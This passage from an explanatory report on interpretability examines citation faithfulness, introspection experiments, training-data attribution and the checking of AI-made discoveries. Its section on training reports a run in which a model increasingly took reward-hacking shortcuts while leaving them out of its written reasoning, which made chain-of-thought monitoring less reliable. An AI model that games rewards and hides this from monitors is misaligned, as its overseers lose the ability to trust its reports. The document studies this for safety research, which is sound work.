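A correct citation is useful even if the model didn't use the source, because the nurse can quickly check the answer against it. But in that case the citation wrongly suggests that the model's answer would change if the leaflet did. A model can also use the source it cites and still have a bad basis for its answer, as when it copies the dose from the label of a product with a nearly identical name.

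Counting citations isn't enough to determine which sources a model used. In the experiment with false articles, the forecaster sometimes mentioned an article only to reject it, so Sarfati and colleagues recorded citations and the forecaster's stance towards the article separately. Removing one source at a time can also miss sources the model used. If three articles report the same fact, the model may use all of them and still give the same answer when any one is missing, so an examiner should also remove them together.

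The forecaster's answers seemed to depend on its articles in general. Its accuracy was 86 to 94 percent when the articles contained the correct answer and about 30 percent when they didn't. Some of that gap may arise because events reporters have already covered are easier to predict.

### Training and what models leave unwritten

Developers can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case involving reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for reward hacking accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning over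 the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite this episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

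The model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so its reasoning remained informative when it admitted to one. The absence of an admission became a less reliable sign that it had not taken a shortcut. Similarly, if developers penalised a model for writing phrases like "I'm not sure, but 40 mg is typical" about medicines, it might guess just as often but write about it less.

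Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than any model current in October 2026, but the test didn't exist when Google released the model, so nobody knew this at the time. A high score shows that a model could keep something out of its reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model does so in practice.

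Models with newer designs may also write out less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports from September that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the sequential thinking of most reasoning models. Such models typically run their activations through the same layers several times before producing the next token. They can then carry out more steps without writing them down, so fewer tasks require written reasoning, and the written reasoning is good evidence of the model's reasons in fewer cases. Probes could still read the activations, but anyone tracing the computation would have more unwritten steps to follow.

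### Reports about internal states

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, as children learn to do at school. But its attribution graph, described earlier, showed separate paths for the approximate sum and the last digit. The model probably learned the description from texts that explain addition, and its own method from practice at predicting the results. The description is a good justification, since anyone can follow it to confirm that the answer is 95, but it is a false report of what the model did.

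Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions that a genuine introspective report has to meet:

- Accuracy: the description of the internal state is correct.
- Grounding: the description depends on that state, so it would change if the state were different. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training.
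- Internality: the influence doesn't pass through the model's own output. A model that rereads its answer and infers that it must have used the leaflet is doing what any other reader could do.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers something about its own state before it reports it. If researchers stimulate a model so that it writes "love" when asked what it is thinking about, it may simply have been pushed towards that word.

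The description of schoolbook addition fails on accuracy alone. Lindsey's experiments test for grounding through concept injection, which changes the model's internal state directly. In one example, researchers recorded the activations for text in capital letters, subtracted those for a control text, and added the difference to the activations of Claude Opus 4.1 while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. The model reported one and connected it with loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred this.

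At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time. Even in successful reports, the model may have invented other details, such as its description of the thought as "overly intense". Lindsey stresses that models still fail most of the time, that injection is an unnatural situation for them, and that the experiments provide only indirect evidence of metacognitive representation.

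Another experiment is closer to asking a model why it gave an answer. The researchers inserted the out-of-place word "bread" as the model's response and then asked about it. The model normally described the word as an accident, but when they also added a representation of "bread" to its activations from before the response, it described the word as intentional. Its account evidently drew on its earlier internal states, which is a form of grounding, but was still false because the researchers had chosen the word. If an account based on earlier activations can be false in this way, even a grounded report that the model meant to answer 40 mg doesn't establish how the answer came about.

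In October 2026, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for a way to detect grounding from a model's internals. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices on behalf of 100 fictional characters, each with random hidden preferences about five attributes of some product. The characters choose the option with the higher score

$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\, \frac{x_i - \min_i}{\max_i - \min_i},$$

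where $p_i$ is the weight on attribute $i$, and the fraction gives the option's position between the lowest and highest possible values. Suppose a character buying a washing machine cares only about noise, with a weight of −100, and capacity, with a weight of 50. A machine at 0.2 on noise and 0.4 on capacity scores 0, and one at 0.6 and 0.8 scores −20, so the character prefers the quieter machine.

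The researchers inferred the weights from the model's choices and, in separate conversations, asked the model what weights it had used. Early in training, its choices already matched the characters' preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports matched its choices poorly (0.25). Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report its weights. A model can therefore become good at a task well before it can accurately describe how it performs the task.

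To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues trained a small set of additional weights on copies of the early and late models to teach them new characters. They estimated how much each part of these weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns with a measure that is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. The measure averaged 0.34 for the 32 models with faithful reports and 0.08 for the 32 with unfaithful ones. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups, as did choosing in the faithful models, but choosing in the unfaithful models relied most on layer 49.

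Interventions supported this. The researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Faithful models needed only one-eighth to one-twelfth as many parts to recover the same share of the effect. Haiku's account of its addition may have been inaccurate for a similar reason, if different parts of the model produce the sum and the explanation.

The method distinguishes the two groups of models better than it classifies individual models, because the groups' scores overlap. Atkinson and colleagues regard a high score as good evidence that a model's reports are faithful, but a low score as only weak evidence that they aren't. Some models with low scores but accurate reports may be correct confabulators, which describe their preferences accurately without drawing on them. The researchers could calculate the scores because they had added the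 weights that stored each character's preferences. A model's knowledge of a medicine, however, is mixed in with everything else it learned, and nobody has shown that the method can test a model's explanation of a single answer like 40 mg.

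## Tracing knowledge back to training data

If the model recalled 40 mg, the figure came from its training text, but that text may include the official label, a textbook and a forum post by someone who half remembered the dose. Training data attribution tries to identify which of these documents are responsible for the answer by estimating what the model would say if it had never seen a given document. Researchers could test this directly by deleting the document, retraining the model and repeating the question, but they can't do this for every document a large model learned from because each test takes a full training run.

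### Estimating the effect of a deletion

Influence functions estimate how deleting a training document would change a model, without retraining it. They come from statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula roughly as follows. Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $L(z,\theta)$ is its loss on document $z$ (how badly it predicts the text), and $q$ is the query, in this case the statement that the maximum dose is 40 mg.

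1. Training looks for the weights $\theta^*$ with the lowest average loss over all $n$ documents. At that minimum, the average gradient (the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight) is zero.
2. Suppose document $z$ counts slightly more than the others, by an extra amount $\epsilon$. The minimum moves to new weights $\theta_\epsilon$, where
$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla L(z_i,\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$
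3. Differentiating this equation with respect to $\epsilon$ shows how fast the weights move:
$$\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$
The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average loss, which describe how sharply it curves. The weights move furthest in directions where the loss is nearly flat.
4. Every document has a share of $1/n$ in the average, so deleting $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$. Multiplying the resulting movement by the query's gradient gives the estimated change in the query's loss:
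$$I(z,q)=\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q,\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

A positive score means that the model would predict the statement less well without the document, so the document supported it.

The formula is easy to check on a model with a single weight $\theta$, its estimate of the dose. The loss on a document that gives the dose $d$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-d)^2$, so each gradient is $\theta-d$ and $H$ is 1. Four documents give 40 and one gives 50, so training sets $\theta$ to the average, 42. For the query "40", the loss and the gradient are then both 2.

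| Document deleted | Weight after retraining | True change in loss | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that gives 40 | 42.5 | +1.125 | +0.8 |
| The one that gives 50 | 40 | −2 | −3.2 |

The estimates have the right signs but the wrong sizes because the formula treats deleting a whole document as a tiny change. If this model were trained on thousands of documents, deleting one would be a tiny change, and the estimates would be almost exact.

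### Why real networks are harder

The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Neural networks usually meet neither condition. Developers rarely train them until the loss stops falling, and the loss can be flat in some directions and curve downwards in others. Researchers can modify $H$ so that the formula still gives an answer, but it then estimates something other than the effect of deleting the document.

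Even the exact effect of deleting one document might not be what an examiner wants. That effect varies a lot with the randomness of training, and measuring it can miss what documents do as a group. If a hundred web pages give the 40 mg figure, deleting any one of them may change nothing, even though together they are the model's only source for it.

The Hessian is also too big to compute. A model with 100 million weights, which is tiny today, has a Hessian with $10^{16}$ entries. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three ways around this, all of which also compress the gradients:

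- GradSim leaves the Hessian out and scores a document by how similar its gradient is to the query's.
- TrackStar replaces the Hessian with a matrix that records how the compressed gradients vary together across documents and queries. This reduces the weight of directions that would otherwise dominate the scores.
- K-FAC approximates the curvature one layer at a time, assuming that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, two matrices with about 10 million entries in total then replace one with 5.6 trillion.

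Other methods follow the training run step by step, so they don't need to assume that it reached a minimum. But Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that these methods assume the simplest form of gradient descent, while developers train nearly all modern models with AdamW, which also keeps running averages of past gradients. Deng and colleagues corrected for this and compared the estimates with the actual effect of rerunning training with a document left out of one step. At the highest learning rate they tried for GPT-2, the correction raised the rank correlation from 0.37 to 0.73. For Llama 3.2 1B, it rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest learning rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest. How far an examiner can trust these estimates therefore depends on details of the training run that only the developer may know.

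### Deleting the evidence for a fact

A document may get a high influence score because of an incidental similarity to the query, such as phrasing. To test whether the scores identify the right documents, Sindlinger and colleagues deleted the evidence for particular facts and retrained the model.

Researchers trained small GPT-2-type models from scratch, one of them on Wikipedia, and tested them on facts such as which country Warsaw is the capital of. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it ranked the right answer first in three phrasings. The researchers considered only the 3,221 facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times in the Wikipedia text, and the model trained on that text knew 20.5 percent of them, or about 660.

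For each fact the model had learned, researchers removed every training sentence that contained both names in the fact. They also removed sentences with only one of the names, unless that name was very common. A new model trained on the remaining text did not learn 261 of the facts.

The second model still got about 400 facts right without training on the sentences most likely to teach them. The filter may have missed some ways of referring to a person or place. Earlier work reviewed in the paper suggests that the model may also have favoured certain answers in general, or inferred the fact from related ones. The second model got some facts right that the first had got wrong. For example, with Warsaw largely gone from its training text, it could correctly name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

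The main test used the 261 lost facts, since there was good reason to think the removed sentences had mattered for them. However, each model was trained only once, so chance differences between the two runs may explain some of the losses. For each fact, the researchers mixed its removed sentences into a pool of five million others and ranked them all by influence, measured as how much more a sentence supported the correct statement than a false one, such as "Paris is in Germany". An examiner who doesn't know the right dose can't make that comparison, but for facts, using the correct statement alone gave similar rankings.

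With the best method, only 26 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained both names. For a model trained on a different collection of texts, where 52 facts were lost, the figure was 35 percent. The methods did better on grammar. For the rule that allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars", up to 86 percent of the top ten were relevant examples.

Most of the other top-ranked sentences had some connection to the fact. With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of the top ten contained only one of the two names. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked highly because the method gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Others used the same relation for a different place, such as "capital of" with Germany.

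The test counts all of these sentences as misses, but some may have helped the model learn the fact, since the researchers had removed many single-name sentences too. Even so, such sentences would be of little use to a nurse. A search for the source of the 40 mg might return a page that mentions the medicine without its dose, or one that gives the maximum dose of another medicine.

### Facts that exist nowhere else

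Researchers can avoid missing evidence by inventing the facts. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3.5-4B on documents about made-up functions that each return a constant value, and about arbitrary rules for sorting objects. Since these facts appear nowhere else, any correct answer must come from the documents that teach them.

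The researchers measured recall, the share of a fact's documents that a method recovered. If ten documents taught a fact and a method ranked six of them in its top ten, its recall was 0.6. When the researchers increased the number of documents per made-up function from one to 50, the recall of one influence method, TRAK, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. The recall of EK-FAC, a refined version of K-FAC, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The researchers then added documents that imitated the question's wording but concerned irrelevant functions. TRAK's recall dropped to nearly zero, and EK-FAC's also fell.

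This is bad news for common medical facts, which many documents repeat in different words. But Yu and colleagues also found out why the methods failed. The evidence in a document usually sits in a few tokens, and most methods average over all of them. In addition, the usual loss hides exactly the tokens that a model has learned best. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, then

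$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}},\qquad L_{\text{log-odds}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose a training document states the maximum dose, and the model now gives the correct token, "40", a probability of 0.99. The usual loss multiplies that token's gradient by 0.01. If the model gives an unimportant word in the next sentence a probability of 0.2, the factor is 0.8, so that word can easily outweigh the dose in the document's gradient.

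Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds loss and kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting, this raised the recall of a simple gradient method from 0.01 to 1.00. Across six methods, the average gains ranged from 35 to 72 percentage points. The new loss also helped on an existing set of real facts. When the researchers deleted the documents TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, accuracy fell by up to 40 percent with the new loss, compared with 8 percent with the old one, so the new scores had identified documents that mattered more.

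These are large improvements, but the made-up facts came from additional training on small collections, and each answer was a single token. Nobody knows whether the fix works as well on the full training text of a large model. The best number of tokens to keep also differed between tasks, and an examiner investigating a real answer has no list of correct documents to help choose that number.

### Searching for matching text

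A much simpler approach is to search the training text for the words of the claim. The standard method, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Sindlinger and colleagues review several studies in which it did surprisingly well. In 2025, Tyler Chang and colleagues found that it beat TrackStar, their own influence method, at finding text that supports a fact. Ruis and colleagues reported the same year that influence scores placed supporting documents among the top 500 in only 30 to 55 percent of cases, in models with 7 and 35 billion weights. BM25 also did well on Yu and colleagues' made-up facts because the function names were distinctive.

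OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models and finds passages in the training data that contain exactly the same strings of words. This is possible because the institute publishes the data, which most large developers don't.

A matching passage shows that the figure was in the training text, and anyone can compare it with the label. It doesn't show that the model's answer depended on that passage, which is what influence methods try to measure. A model could also learn the dose from a table or a differently worded page, which an exact search would miss. In Chang's result, keyword search was better at finding documents that state the fact, but the model may have learned it from other documents, so the result doesn't show that keyword search is better at finding causes.

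The matching passage is probably more useful to a nurse who wants to check the answer, but influence is more useful to an examiner who wants to know why a model tends to do something, especially if the query is a concept rather than a sentence. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that scores for a single sentence favour documents with similar wording. They instead measure a document's influence on a direction in the activations, such as one that a probe has learned for flattery. In their experiments, half of the additional training data was harmful, such as bad medical advice. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining made the model behave less badly, and their method did this better than ordinary influence functions.

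They also found a shortcut that only measures how strongly each training example activates the direction. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples instead of about 20 minutes, with comparable results in many cases. An examiner could use this to look for training examples that taught a model to agree with a nurse's hint. Tracing the dose itself would be harder, since the examiner would first need a direction for that one fact.

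### English questions with Russian answers

An investigation at Anthropic shows that examining a model's internals can lead to a source in its training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the model's activations with natural language autoencoders, which describe them in words. In one conversation, the descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as really a Russian speaker.

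The switch to Russian in that conversation did not depend on the word "vodka" in the prompt. References to Russian appeared in the descriptions before the word "vodka" did, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". They then looked at five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

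The researchers suspected that the training data contained faulty examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

This would explain the model's strange behaviour. In those examples, faint traces of the original language in the prompt were the only clue to the language of the reply, so picking up on them improved the model's predictions, but the same habit was bad for real users. The researchers predicted the fault in the data before they found it, which is good evidence that it caused the switching, although removing the examples and retraining would test this more directly. The case was also unusually easy to investigate because the behaviour was so odd. A wrong dose in a model's answer looks much like a right one, so people may have no reason to search the training data for its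 source.

### Who found the enzyme system?

A dispute from autumn 2026 shows how little outsiders can do without the training data. On 23 September, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 agents, copies of the model that work on a task by themselves, had searched DNA data for 21 hours. The system includes a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats that resembles part of CRISPR, the basis of a gene-editing tool. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude found the system autonomously, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

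Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his unpublished work already described the CRISPR-like discovery credited to Claude. His team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Irish Times. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that researchers had been studying the structures since 2022. Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) covered the dispute for CNN in October.

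Mestre told CNN that "it is essentially the same finding". But according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and acknowledges he can't prove that it did. He thinks it more likely that existing knowledge and human guidance played a bigger part than Anthropic's description suggests. Anthropic told The New York Times in September that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team can't access them.

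There are at least four ways in which the agents could have arrived at the finding, and several may have contributed:

- They noticed the repeats in the DNA data they were searching. One agent wrote that it could see them "by eye", which supports this explanation.
- Claude had learned from published research which systems were worth a closer look. Earlier studies had already identified one of the system's enzymes.
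- Mestre's drafts, or text that drew on them, had entered Claude's training data. Anthropic's statement denies the most obvious route.
- Anthropic's scientists steered the search. The company says that they wrote the initial prompt and did the later laboratory work. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

The agent's remark shows that the repeats were visible in the data, but not why the agents picked this system. They had collected more than 200,000 enzymes and narrowed them to 20 candidates, and prior knowledge could have shaped their choices at any point in that process.

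Outsiders can't compare the two findings while Mestre's work is unpublished. They also can't search Claude's training data for his drafts or compute influence scores, because Anthropic publishes neither the data nor the model's weights. Anthropic could search the data for the drafts if Mestre supplied them. Finding nothing would make the third explanation less likely, though the search might miss a paraphrase. To judge how much the scientists steered the agents, someone would need the full prompts and records of the agents' work.

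Anyone can check for the repeats in the viral DNA, and Anthropic's laboratory found that infected bacteria copied them into short RNA molecules. Recul notes that nobody yet knows what the system does, and that nothing shows it can edit genes. The dispute is about how the agents reached their claim and who deserves credit for it, not whether the repeats exist.

### When the source turns up

If attribution worked perfectly and identified a forum post as the main source of the 40 mg figure, the nurse would know which text to distrust, but someone would still have to compare the post with the label. The influence formula uses gradients and curvature but has no term for a document's reliability. A label and a forum post that contained the same sentence in the same surrounding text would have the same gradient and therefore the same score.

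The number of documents that influenced a claim is not a good guide to its reliability, since many of them may have copied the same mistake. One model learned from invented documents that cakes should be baked at 450°F. Attribution could lead an examiner to those documents, but the examiner would still have to recognise that they were invented.

An examiner also has to establish that the model recalled the figure from training. Influence scores for the statement "the maximum is 40 mg" reflect what training put into the weights, so they would look the same whether the model drew on this information or copied the leaflet. It therefore makes sense to remove the leaflet and the nurse's hint first, and to search the training data only if the model still answers 40 mg.

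Even if the official label then has the highest score, its official status may not be the reason. Researchers could test this by training a model on invented medicines for which labels and forum posts give different doses, and varying how often each dose appears. If the model adopted the label's dose even when the forum's was more common, that would suggest it had learned to favour labels. If it adopted whichever dose appeared more often, it would be right only when the more common dose was correct.

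## Checking claims that go beyond what humans know

An examiner who traces the 40 mg figure to a forum post can still check it against the medicine's label. Some claims can't be checked this way because nobody knows the answer yet. For example, a model might propose a maximum dose for children when no child has ever taken the medicine, or prove a theorem that mathematicians have tried and failed to prove.

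Researchers have dealt with claims that go beyond human knowledge in three ways. They have tested the claim itself, without examining how the model reached it. They have also extracted a concept from a model and taught it to human experts, or identified the signal a model relies on and looked for it in new data.

### A proof that a computer can check

3-SAT is the problem of finding out whether any setting of a group of on-off switches meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three switches. With $n$ switches there are $2^n$ settings, so 100 switches allow about $10^{30}$. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the time any algorithm needs for the hardest cases grows exponentially with $n$, at least as fast as $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c$ above zero.

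In October 2026, an internal OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis by finding an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that, however small $c$ is. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

A Lean proof consists of steps small enough for a program called the kernel to check one by one. The kernel accepts a theorem only if it follows from the stated definitions, earlier theorems and axioms. If a model had found the argument by luck, or copied it from someone's unpublished notes, the kernel would still accept it. A reliabilist can accept the theorem even if the model is unreliable, because the kernel is reliable. The argument's origin would matter for other reasons, such as credit, as in the dispute over Claude's enzyme system.

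The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four increasingly strict checks:

1. The kernel accepts the theorem. This catches gaps in the theorem's own proof, but the theorem may depend on an earlier one whose proof is unfinished.
2. A command lists every axiom that the proof relies on. This reveals unfinished proofs and any assumptions the author has added to Lean's three standard axioms.
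3. A separate tool runs the stored proofs through the kernel again. This catches some bugs, and simple tricks for adding a theorem that the kernel never checked.
4. A tool called comparator checks the proof against a statement that someone trustworthy wrote separately. It builds the proof in an isolated environment and can use several independently written kernels.

The strictest check is for proofs whose author may be trying to cheat. The Lean Language Reference includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this group. Even this check assumes that Lean's logic is sound, that no bug affects all the kernels, and that the trusted statement contains no human error.

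### Whether the theorem is the one people meant

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose the definition of a computer accidentally allowed it to calculate anything in one step. Someone could then prove that 3-SAT takes one step to solve, and the kernel would accept the proof, but the result would have no bearing on ETH. A person has to read the definitions to notice the mistake.

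Stefan Szeider of TU Wien checked OpenAI's statement the day after its release. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, concludes that it correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound on the running time than the manuscript gives. As Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, explains, the bound in Lean is a polynomial in the length of the input multiplied by

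$$2^{O\left(n\,(\log\log n)^2/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The manuscript's bound has $\log\log n$ where the one here has $(\log\log n)^2$, and the Lean proof doesn't cover the manuscript's sharper bound. Either bound implies that ETH is false, because both exponents eventually grow more slowly than $n$.

"Eventually" is important here. Exhaustive search, which tries every setting, has an exponent of $n$. The exponent in the Lean bound is $n$ times a factor, so the bound beats exhaustive search only when that factor is below 1. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant hidden by the $O$, the factor is:

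| Number of switches | Factor |
|---|---|
| $2^{16}$ | 4 |
| $2^{256}$ | 4 |
| $2^{65{,}536}$ | 1 |
| $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ | 0.39 |

Szeider calculated that even the faster version of the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131{,}071}$ variables and clauses (switches and conditions), far more than any computer could store. Someone who read that AI had found a faster way to solve 3-SAT might expect faster software, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any.

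An announcement can also be broader than the proof behind it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, anyone can check OpenAI's mathematics using a Lean proof, but the published result on the equations of fluid flow was narrower than the company's original announcement.

### Where the random numbers came from

Some claims outside mathematics are almost as easy to check. Many websites secure their connections with elliptic curves, including a set that the US standards agency NIST adopted in 2000. Each curve depends on a coefficient produced by running a starting number, the seed, through a scrambling function. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining them. Some people suspected that it had tried many seeds until one gave a curve it could secretly break.

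According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best story until then was that an NSA employee had made the seeds from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". People had tried to find the phrase and failed. Claude instead guessed that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator of the 1990s. Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, describes the steps:

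1. Claude noticed that in some seeds the first bit of every 32-bit block was zero, which had a 1 in 5,810 probability of happening by chance. One common generator would produce this pattern because it outputs only 31 bits at a time.
2. For other seeds, which preserved less of the generator's output, Claude used a standard mathematical technique to recover the generator's internal state.
3. It ran the generator backwards to its starting value. For all ten seeds of one family of curves, this was a clock time between May 1997 and April 1998.

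Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer, wrote a separate program to verify the claim. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) reports that the seed of P-256, the most widely used curve, comes from starting the generator at 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997.

Valsorda didn't need to know how Claude thinks, because the match could hardly be a coincidence. Two years contain about $2^{26}$ seconds. With up to $2^{13}$ candidate seeds for each starting time, the explanation allows about $2^{39}$ seeds. A seed has 160 bits, so the chance that a random one is among them is roughly $2^{39}/2^{160} = 2^{-121}$. Even if Claude had tried a million generators, the chance would be only about $2^{-101}$.

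The match shows how a computer produced the seeds, but not that the NSA chose them innocently, since someone could have tried many starting times. Valsorda also found about twice as many valid seeds as NIST and the other standards body published, and nobody knows why the rest were skipped. He therefore counted how many options the NSA could have had. Any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 valid seeds would give about $2^{26} \times 2^4 = 2^{30}$ options, while the best-known proposal for hiding a weakness needed about $2^{70}$. This count, together with the reproduced seeds, makes deliberate sabotage very implausible.

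The evidence is weaker for a detail about another family of curves. Four of their seeds give starting times in February 1984, but doubling the clock value gives 17 April 1998. Anthropic suggests that the program halved the clock value. That would fit the dates, but nobody has the original program to confirm it.

### When checking costs as much as finding out

The ETH proof and the curve seeds were very hard to find but are easy to check. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* makes a similar point about mathematics, where problems are precise and people can check potential proofs. Most empirical claims are harder to check.

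Suppose a model proposes 40 mg a day as the maximum dose for a group of children who have never taken the medicine. It might argue from how fast the body removes the drug. If all of a daily dose $D$ reaches the blood, the average concentration is

$$C = \frac{D}{24 \times \text{CL}},$$

where CL is the volume of blood cleared of the drug each hour. With a clearance of 5 litres per hour, 40 mg gives 0.33 mg per litre. If harm starts at 0.35, the dose is safe, and Lean could confirm that this follows. But if these children clear only 4 litres per hour, the concentration is 0.42, and the same dose is harmful. Lean can't measure a child's clearance, so the proof would only be as good as the figures that went into it.

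Testing the dose directly would be slow. To be 95 percent confident that a serious side effect occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 patients, researchers would have to treat about 3,000 without seeing a case. If they can't run such a trial, they have to rely on the model's judgement and face the problem of eliciting its latent knowledge. Knowing what the model's answer is based on would be most useful then.

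### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Even when people can check a claim completely, they may not understand it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an OpenAI proof about players who must win many copies of a quantum game at once. Yuen found the interesting ideas deep in OpenAI's paper, presented as if they were obvious, and wrote that the Lean proof "doesn't give me any understanding". OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes manuscripts like this one as raw research data, and the company asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

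People can gain that understanding by working through a proof. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the mathematician Thomas Bloom wrote that people still had a vital role in "discussing, digesting, and improving" an earlier OpenAI proof. But a proof is already written out as text, while a chess program's skill exists only in its weights and in the moves it plays.

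AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero used and humans didn't, then tested whether top players could learn them.

They started from positions where AlphaZero's search had compared a good continuation with a worse one. They recorded the activations for both and looked for a direction in activation space that scored the good continuation higher. Slightly simplified, they solved

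$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad v\cdot z_i^+ \ge v\cdot z_i^- + 1 \quad\text{for every pair } i.$$

Here $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ are the activations for the good and the worse continuation, and $\lVert v\rVert_1$ adds up the sizes of the numbers in $v$. Keeping this sum small pushes most of the numbers to zero, so that the concept depends on only a few parts of the network. The method works the same way on an invented example with two numbers per activation:

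| Pair | Good continuation | Worse continuation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, −1) |
| 2 | (3, 3) | (2, 2.5) | (1, 0.5) |

The solution is $v = (1, 0)$, which scores the good continuation higher by 2 in the first pair and by 1 in the second. The concept does not depend on the second number in the activations.

This procedure can produce a large number of directions, many of them useless or already familiar. Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways:

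- Teachability: they took the positions that best illustrated a concept and trained a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero to imitate the full program on them. They kept the concept if this student then agreed with AlphaZero more often on new positions involving the same concept.
- Novelty: they collected AlphaZero's activations on positions from human games and on positions from its own games. They kept the concept if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its direction better than the patterns from human games did.

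The novelty filter shows that a concept is unusual in recorded human games. A grandmaster could still know the concept but rarely have a chance to use it, or avoid it because they think it unsound.

Schut and colleagues then tested the remaining concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The players first chose moves in positions that illustrated a concept, then saw what AlphaZero would have played. Finally, they chose moves in new positions involving the same concepts, and all four improved. According to Bau Lab's *Week 10*, a set of university course notes, the concepts included quiet moves that provoke long-term weaknesses and queen sacrifices in unexpected situations.

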